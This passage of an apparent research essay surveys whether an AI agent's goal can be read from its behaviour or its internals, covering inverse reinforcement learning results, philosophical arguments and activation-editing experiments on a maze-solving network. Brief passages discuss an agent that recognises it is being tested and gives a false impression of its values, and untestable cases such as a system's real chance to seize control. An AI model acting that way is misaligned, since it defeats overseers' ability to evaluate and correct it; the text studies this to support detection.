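The premise that several goals fit the same tests is true of the training mazes, but researchers can design new tests. Results on inverse reinforcement learning show how much such tests could help distinguish between goals. In this field, an observer tries to infer from an agent's behaviour the reward function it is maximizing. That function describes what the agent values, which may differ from the reward its trainers gave it.

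Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that always maximizes its expected total reward, counting later rewards for less. Infinitely many reward functions can fit even this agent's behaviour in a single environment. A reward function that values everything equally, for instance, fits any behaviour. An observer also can't distinguish rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 from rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number or adding the same amount to each leaves the agent's choices unchanged.

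Better experiments can't remove these two ambiguities, but Amin and Singh regard them as superficial. The important ambiguity arises when two agents with really different values happen to behave the same way in the environment under study.

They illustrate it with an agent on a grid that always takes the shortest route to a square *x*. The agent may value only *x*, or it may also value a square *y* less and pass through it when that adds no steps. The observer can find out by moving the walls. In one new layout, the agent's route shows that it values *y*. In another, it goes to *y* when *y* is at most 4 steps away and *x* is at least 11 steps away. A mouse that sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner could have similarly mixed values, and an observer might learn how it weighs them by using a series of well-chosen mazes.

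Amin and Singh prove that an observer with complete control over the environment can resolve this kind of ambiguity. The observer works with a fixed set of situations, called states, but can decide freely where each action leads. The method begins by offering the agent direct choices between pairs of states, to find the ones it values most and least. For each remaining state *s*, it then offers a choice between staying in *s* and taking a gamble, which leads to the worst state with probability *α* and to the best with probability 1 − *α*. If the agent is indifferent between them, then

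*R(s) = α · R(worst) + (1 − α) · R(best)*

We set the worst state's reward to 0 and the best state's to 1. An agent that is indifferent when *α* is 0.3 must then give *s* a reward of 0.7. Each answer halves the possible range of *α*, and the observer can test many states at once. The number of environments needed for *d* states and a permitted error of *ε* therefore grows only in proportion to log(*d*/*ε*).

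This result strongly supports the behavioural view, but it depends on restrictive assumptions. The agent must behave optimally and have the same reward function in every environment, and its reward must depend only on the state it reaches. The observer must know exactly what each action does. The method doesn't work for an agent that values all states equally, because any behaviour is optimal for such an agent. Amin and Singh consider complete control over the environment unrealistic.

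They therefore also simulated an observer who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid. The agent valued one square at 10, five at 1 and the rest at 0. When the observer saw the agent's policy in only one maze, even the best standard method they tried misjudged the value of some square by more than 5. They did better by choosing a series of mazes, each meant to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the same idea to human experts by choosing successive environments for them to act in.

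A limitation that matters more for goal misgeneralization is that the theorem lets the observer change how the states connect but doesn't provide new states. If the cheese is in the corner in every available state, "values cheese" and "values the corner" give the same reward to the same states. The observer could recover that reward exactly and still not know which description was correct. Adding states with the cheese elsewhere would solve the problem, but somebody has to realize they are needed. That is easy in this example but harder when nobody knows which features of the training situations the agent may have picked up on.

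The theorem also does not show that the recovered reward function exists anywhere inside the agent. The same procedure would recover the same reward function from a network that followed rules without representing any goal, provided that the network's choices were optimal for that function.

### When the observer misunderstands how the agent chooses

Any method of inferring goals from behaviour needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how an agent's goals produce its actions. In the simplest model, the agent acts optimally. In another common model, Boltzmann rationality, the agent can make mistakes but is more likely to choose better actions. In a third, causal entropy maximization, the agent acts as randomly as its level of success permits. MacDermott and colleagues based their proposed measure on this third model.

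Real agents may not follow any of these models. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate sought to determine exactly which departures from each model an observer can tolerate. In a follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they concluded that a very mild mistake in the behavioural model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function.

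An invented example shows how an error could grow. Suppose a mouse values the cheese 2.5 times as much as the corner, and each extra step reduces the value of reaching a place by 5%. A run ends when the mouse reaches either place. If the cheese is 20 steps farther than the corner, the extra steps multiply the cheese's value by 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The cheese is then worth about 0.9 times as much as the corner, so the mouse goes to the corner.

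An observer who assumes that value falls by 1% per step will interpret the mouse's choice differently. At that rate, 20 extra steps multiply the value of the cheese by about 0.82, so an optimal mouse would choose the corner only if it valued the cheese at most 1.22 times as much as the corner. The observer knows the maze and has observed the mouse's behavior accurately, but underestimates how much it values the cheese by half or more.

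Skalse and Abate's result shows that large errors are possible, but not that they are typical. They are mainly concerned with human preferences, which they believe relate to behaviour in a far more complex way than any of the three models allows. A trained network might fit a simple model better or worse than a person does. The result also doesn't automatically favour internal methods, because reading a goal from activations requires a theory of how those activations produce behaviour, and that theory could also be wrong.

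### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

An observer who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to predict what it will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove this for agents that choose as if guided by a world model, a set of assumptions about what causes what. The agent picks whichever decision its world model predicts will give the highest average utility. Bellot and colleagues also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning it is right about the effects of each decision in the training environment. The observer can see the agent's inputs, its decisions and the results, including the utility, but not its world model.

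Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It has learned exactly how well each treatment works in its usual patients. Doctors consider using it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree about everything in the training data but imply opposite choices for the new patients.

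| | Good outcomes with treatment 0 | Good outcomes with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual patients, both world models | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, first world model | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, second world model | 80% | 40% |

The AI has the same goal in both cases, but it would give the new patients treatment 1 under the first world model and treatment 0 under the second. We can't tell from its record which model it has.

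In training, 40% of patients had the relevant blood pressure without the second drug. Treatment 1 had good outcomes for all of that group and treatment 0 for half, which adds 0.2 to treatment 1's overall advantage. The other 60% never had that blood pressure, so the data don't show how they would respond. If treatment 0 would help all of them and treatment 1 none, treatment 1's advantage is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. If the reverse is true, it is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Since the advantage could be positive or negative, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

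Bellot and colleagues prove a general condition under which an observer can rule out at least one decision after an intervention that fixes some variables at known values. The observer learns more from the record if the agent often met those values in training, and less as they become rarer, because the unknown part of the calculation grows. Data from other environments where experimenters have already fixed some of the same variables narrow the range of possibilities.

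They obtain a much more pessimistic result when the agent learns that part of its environment has changed but not how. The observer then can't rule out any decision, whatever the agent did in training. Some information about the change can help. If the AI is moving to a hospital with older patients, for example, their blood-pressure readings may narrow the possibilities even if nobody knows why the readings differ. In the worked example, however, the readings weren't enough to exclude either treatment.

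All of these results assume that the observer can measure the agent's real utility. Under goal misgeneralization, the observer can't assume this, because the agent may have learned to pursue a proxy that merely accompanied the intended outcome in training. Bellot and colleagues show that if the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to the intended outcome, the agent's record places no limits on what it might prefer in a new environment. If the two are closely related, the record still provides some information. For example, if at least 90% of the medical AI's good outcomes are also good by the AI's own standard, the lowest possible advantage for treatment 1 falls from −0.4 to −0.64, and the lowest for treatment 0 falls from −0.8 to −0.82.

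These are limits on what an observer can prove. They allow for every world model consistent with the record, including ones that training would be very unlikely to produce. An observer who understands the training method may have good reason to expect one decision without being able to rule out the others. Brown and Young could usually predict their agents' choices between new pairs of objects, which shows that behaviour can be a good guide when new situations resemble old ones. Bellot and colleagues use their causal model as a mathematical description of an agent's behaviour, and don't claim that the agent literally contains a world model.

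### How far better tests can go

Someone who holds the behavioural view can accept all of this and reply that researchers should run better tests. Moving the cheese out of the top-right region would distinguish policy A from policy B. Amin and Singh give a method for choosing informative environments, and Bellot and colleagues prove that more environments can narrow the predictions.

Carlsmith, who also wants researchers to develop internal methods, thinks that serious behavioural research could be extremely powerful. Experiments on people are slow, expensive and ethically restricted, but researchers can test an AI system on an enormous range of inputs at computer speed. When they find an input that produces bad behaviour, they can vary it until they learn what causes the behaviour, and they can repeat this after each change to the system's training. People already trust one another mainly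 on the basis of behaviour. Carlsmith thinks it may not be that hard to reach a point where we would trust an AI system of roughly human ability more than a person if either had a chance to take over the world.

But researchers can't test some situations. The most important are those where the test itself would be dangerous. If developers want to know whether a system would seize control given a real opportunity, they can't safely give it one. Other situations don't exist yet. Carlsmith's examples include a world in which someone has cured cancer and one in which the system has become much more intelligent. Some tasks take months to complete, so researchers could observe only a few. Fewer tests are safe with more capable systems, because a system that is very good at hacking or manipulation might be dangerous even in an ordinary conversation or on an ordinary computer.

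An untested situation can still be predictable. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, though the friend has never had one. Engineers landed people on the moon on the first attempt. The question is how confident anyone can be when a prediction has to be right the first time and the system is much less familiar than a friend.

Amin and Singh assume that the observer knows the agent's environment. This assumption can fail if the agent recognizes that it is being tested. If it expects people to release it, retrain it or shut it down depending on the results, its choices have consequences outside the maze, so its environment is larger than the one the observer has in mind. The agent may behave optimally in that larger environment while giving the observer a false impression of its values.

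None of these obstacles affects the maze mouse. Researchers can put the cheese anywhere without risk, and nothing suggests that the mouse knows it is being watched. The clearest example of goal misgeneralization is therefore one where behavioural tests work well. The argument from untested situations is strongest for much more capable systems, where an inner goal would probably also be harder to find.

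Even there, it more clearly supports examining a system's internals than defining a goal as an internal state. Shimi's behavioural definition already allowed researchers to use internals as clues to what a system would do in untested environments.

The internal view also requires that the inner state explain the behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this is true of mesa-optimizers, which behave as they do because they select actions according to their mesa-objectives. If they are right, the mesa-objective causes the behavioural goal. However, this applies only to networks that have a mesa-objective, and their definition leaves open how many do.

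### Read access

*Read access* is the ability to learn what a system is pursuing from its internals, without inferring it from behaviour. Its main attraction is that developers could use it to predict behaviour in situations they can't safely create. If they could see that a system chooses actions by whether they lead to a particular outcome, they could ask which actions would lead there when the system has a real opportunity to escape control. In the simple case of policy B, someone who found and understood the rule "if the cheese is outside the top-right region, go to the corner" could predict the mouse's failure without building a new maze.

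Carlsmith argues that understanding how a system thinks and makes decisions would make its behaviour on new inputs much easier to predict, and would help catch a system that was only pretending to behave well.

Besides the goal, developers would need to know what the system believes about the new situation and how it turns goals and beliefs into actions. Bellot and colleagues' medical AI, for example, has the same goal under both world models but chooses different treatments. Bellot and colleagues hope their results will encourage work on inferring world models, and Carlsmith includes a system's world model and reasoning among the things researchers should try to understand.

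Developers would also need to know that they hadn't missed anything. A network might have several goals, or a goal that only becomes active in unusual circumstances, like the corner in policy B. Carlsmith worries that it may be too hard in practice to understand a network completely enough to be highly confident of having missed nothing important. There may also be limits in principle. A system more intelligent than people might use concepts that people can't understand, and some of what a network computes may have no explanation much simpler than the network itself.

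Finally, researchers can only check that a method of reading goals works by comparing its results with behaviour in situations they can create. When they then rely on it in a dangerous situation, they assume it will still work there. Read access would replace the assumption that an agent will keep behaving as it did in tests with the assumption that a method will keep reading the agent correctly. The second assumption could be much safer, especially if researchers understood why the method worked, but researchers would need separate evidence for it. Carlsmith therefore wants researchers to study internals and behaviour together, by changing a system's internals, recording how its behaviour changes across many safe inputs, and using the results to build theories that predict its behaviour on new ones.

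## The view that there is no single fact about an agent's goal

People who define goals by behaviour and those who define them by internal states both expect to find a single fact about what an agent's goal is. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that there is one. On their view, two formal models of an agent can imply different goals for the same system without either being wrong. They raise separate objections to behavioural and internal measures, and some are much easier to answer than others.

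### An empty maze

Rajcic and Søgaard object to the measure that MacDermott and colleagues proposed, which scores a policy by how well a goal predicts its choices. In a maze with no cheese, no route is better than any other for reaching cheese, so a mouse that wants cheese may behave just like one that wanders at random. The score is then zero, which seems right. But Rajcic and Søgaard argue that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in that maze, so strictly speaking every behaviour is equally directed at the cheese.

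This is a problem only for someone who judges the mouse by that one maze. The behavioural view considers behaviour across many environments, so researchers can put the cheese back and see what changes. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves describe the problem as technical and say it would be easy to fix.

They describe a harder case in which two mice race for the same cheese. If one mouse sees its rival move away from the cheese, the rival may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell. The first mouse's best response depends on which it is, and the rival's best move depends on what it expects the first mouse to conclude. The calculations soon become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows. This problem matters for AI systems that deal with people and with one another, but it doesn't arise for the maze mouse, which has no rival.

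### This cheese, any cheese or food

Rajcic and Søgaard also ask what the mouse's goal is. It might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. It might be to eat the cheese now or to claim it and eat it later. More generally, they argue that we can describe a goal as a list of conditions and always add another, as when "win the match" becomes "win the match in under an hour". They call this the problem of granularity. They think it is very hard to tell such goals apart without precise definitions, which are impractical outside toy examples.

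Researchers can turn any one of these questions into an experiment, for instance by replacing the cheese with other food. But they can't test every condition someone might add, so some descriptions will always fit equally well.

### One goal in many networks

An alarm clock can run on a spring or a battery. Philosophers use the term *multiple realizability* when the same thing can exist in many physical forms. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goals are also multiply realizable. Two networks could both send a mouse to the cheese in every maze in quite different ways, and a single network could have several ways of doing it. A probe that recognizes the pursuit of cheese in one network might fail in another.

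Rajcic and Søgaard tested this idea by training up to 1,000 linear networks, which only multiply and add. Each network learned one of two tasks, both of which involved sorting points into two groups. The researchers made the groups easy to separate so that training was sure to succeed. They then trained a probe to identify each network's task from its raw weights. With enough networks for a reliable result, the probe did no better than chance on networks left out of its training. A more flexible, non-linear probe did no better. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded in networks, although they acknowledge that the choice of probe may have affected the result.

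A network's task can be hard to read from its weights. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a weight *a* and then by a weight *b*. If its task is to give positive inputs a positive output, *a* and *b* must have the same sign, as with 2 and 3 or −2 and −3. If its task is to give them a negative output, *a* and *b* must have opposite signs, as with 2 and −3 or −2 and 3. Neither weight alone is enough to identify the task, and no weighted sum of the two separates all four networks by task. But running the network on the number 1 gives 6 or −6, which is enough to identify it.

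Using the probes that found the cheese's position in *High-level interpretability* is more like running the network, because each probe reads one network's activations as that network processes many mazes. The probe only has to recognize cheese in the form that this network uses, rather than in every possible network, so we can infer little about it from the failure with raw weights.

The experiment also differs from a test for goal misgeneralization. The networks sorted points and had no outcome to steer towards, and the correct answer for the probe was the task each network had been trained on. That would be the wrong answer for a mouse that was trained to reach cheese but runs to the corner instead.

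Multiple realizability still limits what probes can show. A probe that works on one network may not work on another, or on the same network after more training. If a probe finds no sign of the cheese, the network may represent the cheese in a form the probe can't detect, or it may not represent the cheese at all. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research that found cells in the brains of real mice that track an animal's progress through a task. They interpret this to mean that a mouse can use its sense of progress to reach several different outcomes without explicitly representing any of them.

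### A mouse that looks for something yellow

Rajcic and Søgaard's other objection to internal measures relies on *externalism*, the view that what a mental state is about depends partly on the world outside. An astronaut on her way to the Evening Star is on her way to Venus, whether or not she knows they are the same. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. A perfect reading of its network would show "yellow". The mouse is a cheese-seeker because the yellow things in its surroundings are cheese, and no probe could detect that fact inside the network.

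The philosopher David Chalmers wants researchers to read goals and beliefs from the internals of AI systems, so he has to answer this objection. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) suggests that researchers could include facts about the system's surroundings in their evidence, restrict themselves to the part of a goal's content that depends only on the system, or compromise by using descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water".

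For the mouse, the equivalent description is "the yellow thing in this maze". It is more useful than "cheese" for diagnosing goal misgeneralization, because it correctly predicts that the mouse will also chase yellow things that aren't cheese.

One real example is the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on a yellow line, which usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment in simpler mazes with 100 agents. The agents differed only in their random seed, a number that determined their initial weights and the mazes they trained on. Most of them strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line to the gem.

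Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the way those agents receive colour explains their behaviour better than a learned goal of seeking lines. Each pixel reaches the network as three numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent that learned to spot the yellow line by its red values can easily pick out a yellow gem but not a green line. The researchers think the agents that chose the green line had learned to use the green values instead. To check this, they trained 100 more agents in mazes with plain black backgrounds. Agents' preference for a green line over a red one accounted for about 56% of the variation in their preference for the yellow gem over the red line. The researchers had expected a closer relationship, so something else probably influenced some of the agents.

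"Something yellow" was therefore too coarse a description for many of these agents, just as "cheese" was for the imagined mouse. This is the same problem of granularity, but here the researchers found at least a partial answer by changing the objects in the maze. The answer also varied from agent to agent. Of 512 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach a white line, only one navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A diagnosis of one agent may not hold for another with the same training.

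### Why some attributions are better than others

Rajcic and Søgaard draw much of their position from the intentional stance. On their reading, several goal attributions can be equally valid if each predicts behavior well in its own context, so anyone who takes the stance must give up on measuring goals objectively.

Dennett, who proposed the stance, did not draw that conclusion. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes two opposing opinions about belief. According to one, having a belief is like having a virus, a plain internal fact that observers may have to guess at. According to the other, it is like having talent or style, and whether someone has it depends on the interests of the person asking. Dennett rejects the choice between them. He holds that belief is perfectly objective, but that we can detect it only by using a certain strategy for prediction and confirm it only by checking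 how well that strategy works.

To use the strategy, we work out what a system ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and predict its behaviour from that. Dennett compares this with astrology, another strategy for predicting what people will do, which anyone can adopt but whose predictions fail. Taking a stance towards a system therefore doesn't guarantee that the stance will predict its behaviour.

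A decade later, Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity in *Real Patterns*. Nobody could find an object's centre of gravity by taking the object apart, but physicists have good reason to talk about it. He contrasted it with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost. The two points are equally abstract, but only the centre of gravity is useful to science. If goals are like centres of gravity, attributing one goal to a network can be much better than attributing another, even though no part of the network is the goal.

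Dennett also answers the problem of granularity by arguing that language often makes us state desires more precisely than we have them, as when a customer orders baked beans and the waiter asks how many. It may be a fact that a mouse wants cheese and not the corner, even if there is no fact about whether it wants this cheese or cheese in general.

It is harder to explain what makes one attribution better than another. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The theorist may attribute any goal and any beliefs about its environment to the system, as long as its behaviour would be the best way to achieve that goal if those beliefs were true. They prove that every system has at least one such interpretation, and there are usually many. For example, if the system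 never acts at random, the theorist can always say it believes that any action other than the one it takes would permanently ruin its chances of success.

McGregor and colleagues doubt this interpretation would ever help explain a real agent. But their framework can't yet rank interpretations, and they call this a crucial omission because Dennett held that the intentional stance works much better for some systems than for others. They suspect a solution would have to account for an agent's limits, such as limited memory.

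Jonathan Bennett, another philosopher, proposes in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that we should attribute a goal to an animal only when no single mechanism explains the behavior that the goal would explain. An animal gets food in many ways, in response to many different things it senses, and probably no single physical mechanism explains all and only those actions. Their common feature is that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. By this standard, a variety of mechanisms is a reason to attribute a goal, whereas Rajcic and Søgaard treat it as an obstacle to finding one. If researchers found one simple mechanism behind every run to the corner, someone who holds the internal view might say that they had found the mouse's goal, but on Bennett's condition the mechanism would make talk of a goal unnecessary.

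### Whether to start with behaviour or internals

Someone can distrust internal methods without doubting that there are facts about goals. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, consider these methods too fragile to show on their own whether we can trust, predict or steer a language model. Researchers often list the typical features of a belief, a desire or an intention, look for an internal state that has them, and conclude that the model has the corresponding attitude. Friedman and Duede object that the same evidence often fits other attitudes too.

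One of their examples is the difference between believing something and merely accepting it as a basis for action, as a lawyer might accept a client's story during a trial. A probe that separates statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false could respond the same way to belief and acceptance. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary the evidence and the stakes and observe the model's behavior, because beliefs change with the evidence while acceptance changes with the stakes.

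In another example, a model writing a rhyming couplet was preparing to end a line with "hat", but the alternative "cat" continued to influence what it wrote. The researcher took this as a sign that the model was not committed to its choice the way a person with an intention is. But people committed to a plan often keep a fallback in mind, so the finding also fits a model that has both.

Friedman and Duede draw a lesson from neuroscience research on weakly electric fish, which sense objects in the dark with an electric field and adjust it when another fish's field interferes. Scientists first studied this response with electrical signals that covered the whole fish. When they later observed how the fish hunt, they realized that prey produce much narrower signals. They then tested signals like these and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

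Friedman and Duede therefore want research to begin with *severe tests* of behaviour in many contexts. A test of a hypothesis is severe if a system would almost certainly fail it if the hypothesis were false. Putting the cheese in the bottom-left corner is a much more severe test of whether the mouse seeks cheese than leaving it in the top-right corner. For language models, they suggest varying the prompts, the available tools and the length of the conversation. They expect slow progress, because a result from one context may not hold in another. They regard this caution as a virtue, but their method offers no special way to handle situations that researchers can't safely create.

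Chalmers starts from a system's internal states. He argues that finding the concept of war active in a system is not enough, because the system might believe that a war has begun or have the goal of starting one. He wants researchers to identify both the attitude and its content, and ultimately to build a "thought logger" that records a system's main goals and beliefs over time. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. He thinks this could take decades, but points out that researchers can know nearly everything about an AI system's computation, which is not true of a brain's.

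His best reply to the fragility objection is that researchers can test a probe by intervening on the network's activations. He describes a network trained on the board game Othello, in which a probe could read whether the tile on a square was black or white. When researchers edited the activations so that the probe read a black tile as white, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. If the probe had found only an accidental correlation, the edit would probably not have had that effect. This is close to a severe test, but of a belief about the board rather than a goal.

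Chalmers concedes that it isn't obvious how probing could extend to goals without independent information about them. Researchers need examples with known answers to train a probe, and while they know which squares hold black tiles, they often don't know what a system's goals are. Much of the independent information would presumably have to come from behaviour, which is a strong point in favour of Friedman and Duede. They accept that interpretability research is worth pursuing, and Chalmers thinks that several kinds of explanation can be useful at once, so the disagreement is largely about which evidence should come first.

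### Cheese or corner?

Most of the objections matter less when we ask only whether the mouse is going for the cheese or the corner. At a decision square, the mouse can reach either, so the case of the empty maze is irrelevant. "This cheese", "any cheese" and "food" all predict the same turn, so we don't need to choose between them. Other networks might pursue the same goal by other means, but researchers have only one network to explain. A mouse that tracks yellow would also turn towards the cheese, but a yellow object other than cheese would let researchers tell the two goals apart.

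A harder problem, which McGregor and colleagues made precise, is that different combinations of beliefs and goals can explain the same behaviour. A mouse that runs to the corner may want the corner, or it may want cheese and believe that the cheese is there. Dennett's rules favour the first interpretation, because a system should normally believe the relevant truths that its experience makes available, and the mouse's picture of the maze shows where the cheese is. But a false belief can be reasonable if it has the right history, and in training the cheese was always in the corner. One test would be to let the mouse reach the empty corner and see whether it then looks for the cheese. The result would bear on how to correct the mouse and on whether its goal was wrong at all, since a mouse that wants cheese but looks for it in the wrong place has the intended goal.

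The question also assumes that the mouse has one goal in every maze. The sceptics have a point here, because the mouse trained with cheese in the 5-by-5 region goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. But where it goes in each maze is still an objective question, and researchers can test any proposed answer on new mazes. Rajcic and Søgaard could accept this, since they allow that measures of goal-directedness may be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

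## What editing the maze-solving network showed

Of Langosco and colleagues' fifteen maze-solving networks, Mini and colleagues chose the one trained with cheese in a 5-by-5 region because the mouse it controls goes to the cheese in only some mazes. The network is also big enough to be hard to understand, but anyone can follow its behavior by watching the mouse. It has 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture.

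Before looking for a goal inside the network, the researchers studied its behaviour to find out whether any features of a maze predicted which way the mouse would go.

### Predicting cheese or corner from the maze

The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of its 5,239 runs, so a useful method for predicting whether it will reach the cheese has to be more accurate than always guessing that it will.

The researchers measured eleven features of each maze, nearly all of them distances. To predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese, they fitted a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability. With three of the features, its predictions were correct in 82.4% of the runs they had held back for testing. These features were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both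 in a straight line and in steps. The greater each distance, the less likely the mouse was to reach the cheese.

These three features cut the share of wrong predictions from 28.6% to 17.6%, so the mouse's choice between cheese and corner isn't purely random. Chance may still play some part, because the network outputs move probabilities and each move is a random draw from them.

The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese improves the formula's predictions, which is odd because a mouse can't walk through walls. An efficient cheese-seeker would respond to how many steps away the cheese is, not how close it looks. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby helps trigger the pursuit of it, but they are less sure of this than of the effect of the number of steps. The two distances are hard to separate because they have a correlation of 0.89 in these mazes, and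 dropping either from the formula lowers its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Dropping the cheese's distance from the corner lowers accuracy to 75.9%.

Overlapping features can also make a regression unstable, so that a feature seems to attract the mouse in one sample and repel it in another. The researchers therefore refitted the formula with six features on 2,000 random splits of the data. Accuracy rose to 84.1%, but only the original three features always had an effect in the same direction. Those three also had mostly similar effects in the networks trained with regions from 3-by-3 to 15-by-15.

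### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

To find activations that tracked the cheese, the researchers put it in different places in the same maze and plotted the activations of a layer about halfway through the network. In 11 of the layer's 128 channels, the high activations moved with the cheese. Peli Grietzer, one of the team, had found channel 55 while looking through the channels that changed when the cheese was absent. Setting all of channel 55's activations to zero made the mouse slightly less drawn to the cheese and had no other obvious effect.

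The plots show only that these activations follow the cheese, and a network can compute something that doesn't affect its output. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), which examines a network that plays a box-pushing puzzle, notes that a probe may likewise predict information from a network's activations even if the network never uses it. To test whether the Sokoban network used this information, the researchers edited its activations to change the probes' readings and counted how often the agent's action changed accordingly.

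Mini and colleagues tested their eleven channels by resampling them. In each of 200 mazes, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze and checked whether the network's most likely action at the decision square changed. It changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

If the channels affected the mouse's choice only by marking the cheese's position, the 11% should have been close to zero. They must also affect it in some other way, though apparently more weakly. The 40% is harder to interpret. It could fall well short of 100% even if the mouse relied on these channels alone, because the mouse often has to make the same turn for two different cheese positions. But it also counts any change of action, whereas the Sokoban measure counts only changes that match the edit.

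In individual mazes, when the donor's cheese was near the top right, the mouse went to where that cheese had been. When the donor's cheese was at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top-right corner. The mouse often ignores real cheese that far from the corner, so we would expect this if the channels mark the cheese's position. We would also expect it if the edit had little effect, so the bottom-right cases are weak evidence.

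The researchers also ran a broader check on every open square in 30 mazes. They measured how much resampling changed the action probabilities on average, and repeated the procedure with eleven other random channels.

| Channels resampled | Donor cheese in the same place | Donor cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

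Moving the donor's cheese increased the effect of the cheese-tracking channels but not of the others, which supports a special connection between these channels and the cheese. However, the increase was modest, and the cheese-tracking channels also changed behaviour more than the others when the cheese was in the same place, which we wouldn't expect if they carried only its position.

Mini and colleagues acknowledge that these results are somewhat weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely accurate. They suggest that they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on the mouse's actions in general. The average is also an insensitive measure, because most squares in a maze offer no real choice between cheese and corner, and completely reversing the mouse's choice at one junction would barely affect it. That may be why the contrast is much sharper at decision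 squares.

### Steering with one activation

Mini and colleagues set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 to test whether they could write a new location into the network. The channel's grid is coarser than the maze's 25-by-25 grid, so each activation corresponds to a patch about one and a half squares wide. In several of the mazes they show, the mouse went to the chosen patch instead of the real cheese. In others, it ignored the edit, much as it sometimes ignores cheese.

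To measure how well this works across a whole maze, the researchers needed to compare near and far targets. The chance of following a path without a wrong step shrinks as the path gets longer, even if the mouse is equally reliable at each step. They therefore used the *normalized path probability*, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct actions along the way:

*P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)*

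Here *n* is the number of steps on the shortest path from the start to the target, and *p₁* to *pₙ* are the network's probabilities for the correct steps. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one shortest path. If a mouse takes each of ten steps correctly with probability 0.9, it has a 35% chance of getting all ten right, but its normalized path probability is 0.9. The normalized probability would also be 0.9 for twenty such steps.

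A high score doesn't always mean that the mouse will reach the target. Suppose it takes nine of the ten steps correctly with probability 0.99 each, but makes the correct turn at one junction with probability only 0.05. It will follow the whole path less than 5% of the time, but its score will still be about 0.73. The score is best used to compare edits in the same mazes, not as a success rate.

For these comparisons, the researchers removed the cheese and targeted each open square in turn. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels, setting one activation in each to +1.0. The score describes a typical step, so the difference compounds over a path. On a ten-step path, 0.647 corresponds to a 1.3% chance of making no mistakes, and 0.695 to 2.6%. Editing more channels helped even when the researchers made the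 single-channel edit stronger, so the influence of the cheese seems to be spread across several channels.

Editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues take this as evidence that the network also tracks the cheese in ways they hadn't found. They are probably right, but some of the gap could also arise because raising one cell in each of eleven channels only roughly imitates the pattern of activations that real cheese produces.

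The edits also competed with the mouse's tendency to head for the top right. They steered it less reliably to squares farther from the path between its starting corner, at the bottom left, and the top right. When the researchers edited the seven most effective channels, the average score fell from about 0.9 for squares on that path to below 0.3 for squares 25 steps from it. At every distance, the score was still higher than with the unedited network.

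### Subtracting the cheese

Subtracting the cheese vector changes many activations at once. The vector is the difference *C* − *N* between the layer's activations with and without cheese, both recorded with the mouse at the start. At the starting square, the current activations *A* equal *C*, so subtracting the vector gives *C* − (*C* − *N*) = *N*, and the network computes exactly what it would have computed without cheese. Turner, who proposed and supervised the project, points out that this no longer holds once the mouse moves. *A* changes with the mouse's position while the vector stays the same, so subtracting it is not guaranteed to remove the cheese's effect.

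Across 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding random numbers of similar size instead made the mouse's behaviour somewhat incoherent, so the cheese vector doesn't work merely by disrupting the network.

In some mazes, subtracting the vector made the mouse behave exactly as it did when the same maze had no cheese. In others its behavior differed, so hiding the cheese is only a good approximation of what subtracting the vector does. Subtracting a vector taken from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first. The vector therefore seems to represent cheese at a particular place rather than a general desire for cheese, which should have worked wherever the cheese was.

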